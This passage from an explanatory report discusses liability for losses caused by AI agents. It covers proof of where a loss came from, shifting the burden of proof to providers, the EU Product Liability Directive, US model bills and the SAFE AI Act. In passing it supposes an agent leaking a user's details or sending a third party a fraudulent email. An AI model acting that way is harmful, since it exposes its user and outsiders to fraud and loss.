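Proving where a loss came from may be the hardest problem. If someone opens a credit account in the traveller's name in October, she can't easily show that the details came from her agent rather than from one of the many companies that hold them. If the company in the example owes half of every loss, but users can notice and prove only 40% of losses, it repays a fifth of the total. Waiting then saves the company $8 million, and users value their share at $5.6 million. The combined $13.6 million is too little to make it wait.

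Lawmakers could shift the burden of proof to the provider. US banks already have to show that a disputed payment was authorised. Muse keeps a list of everything it has done, and a rule could require a provider to produce such a record or pay the claim. This would settle many disputes about bookings. It would help less when an inbox has been copied, since the record might show only that the agent read some email, as it normally does.

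### Proposals and their status

The EU is closest to changing its rules. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It covers injuries, damaged property and the loss of personal files, but not a breach of privacy alone or money wasted on a wrong booking. It also exempts free software that people supply outside a business, which could include OpenClaw.

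In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published two model bills for US states, which have no legal force unless a legislature adopts them. One would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, forbid them to force victims into arbitration, and give victims six years to sue from when they discover the injury. That time limit would suit harms that emerge slowly, such as identity fraud, but any loss from the traveller's inbox would fall far short of catastrophic harm. The other bill would treat the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Courts would consider the developer's testing and control mechanisms when deciding whether a model was defective.

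The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, comes closer to covering the cousin's case. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Those actions could include sending the cousin a fraudulent email. The act might not cover the traveller, because she is the developer's customer, or losses an agent caused by doing what its user asked. As of 5 December 2026, it is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.
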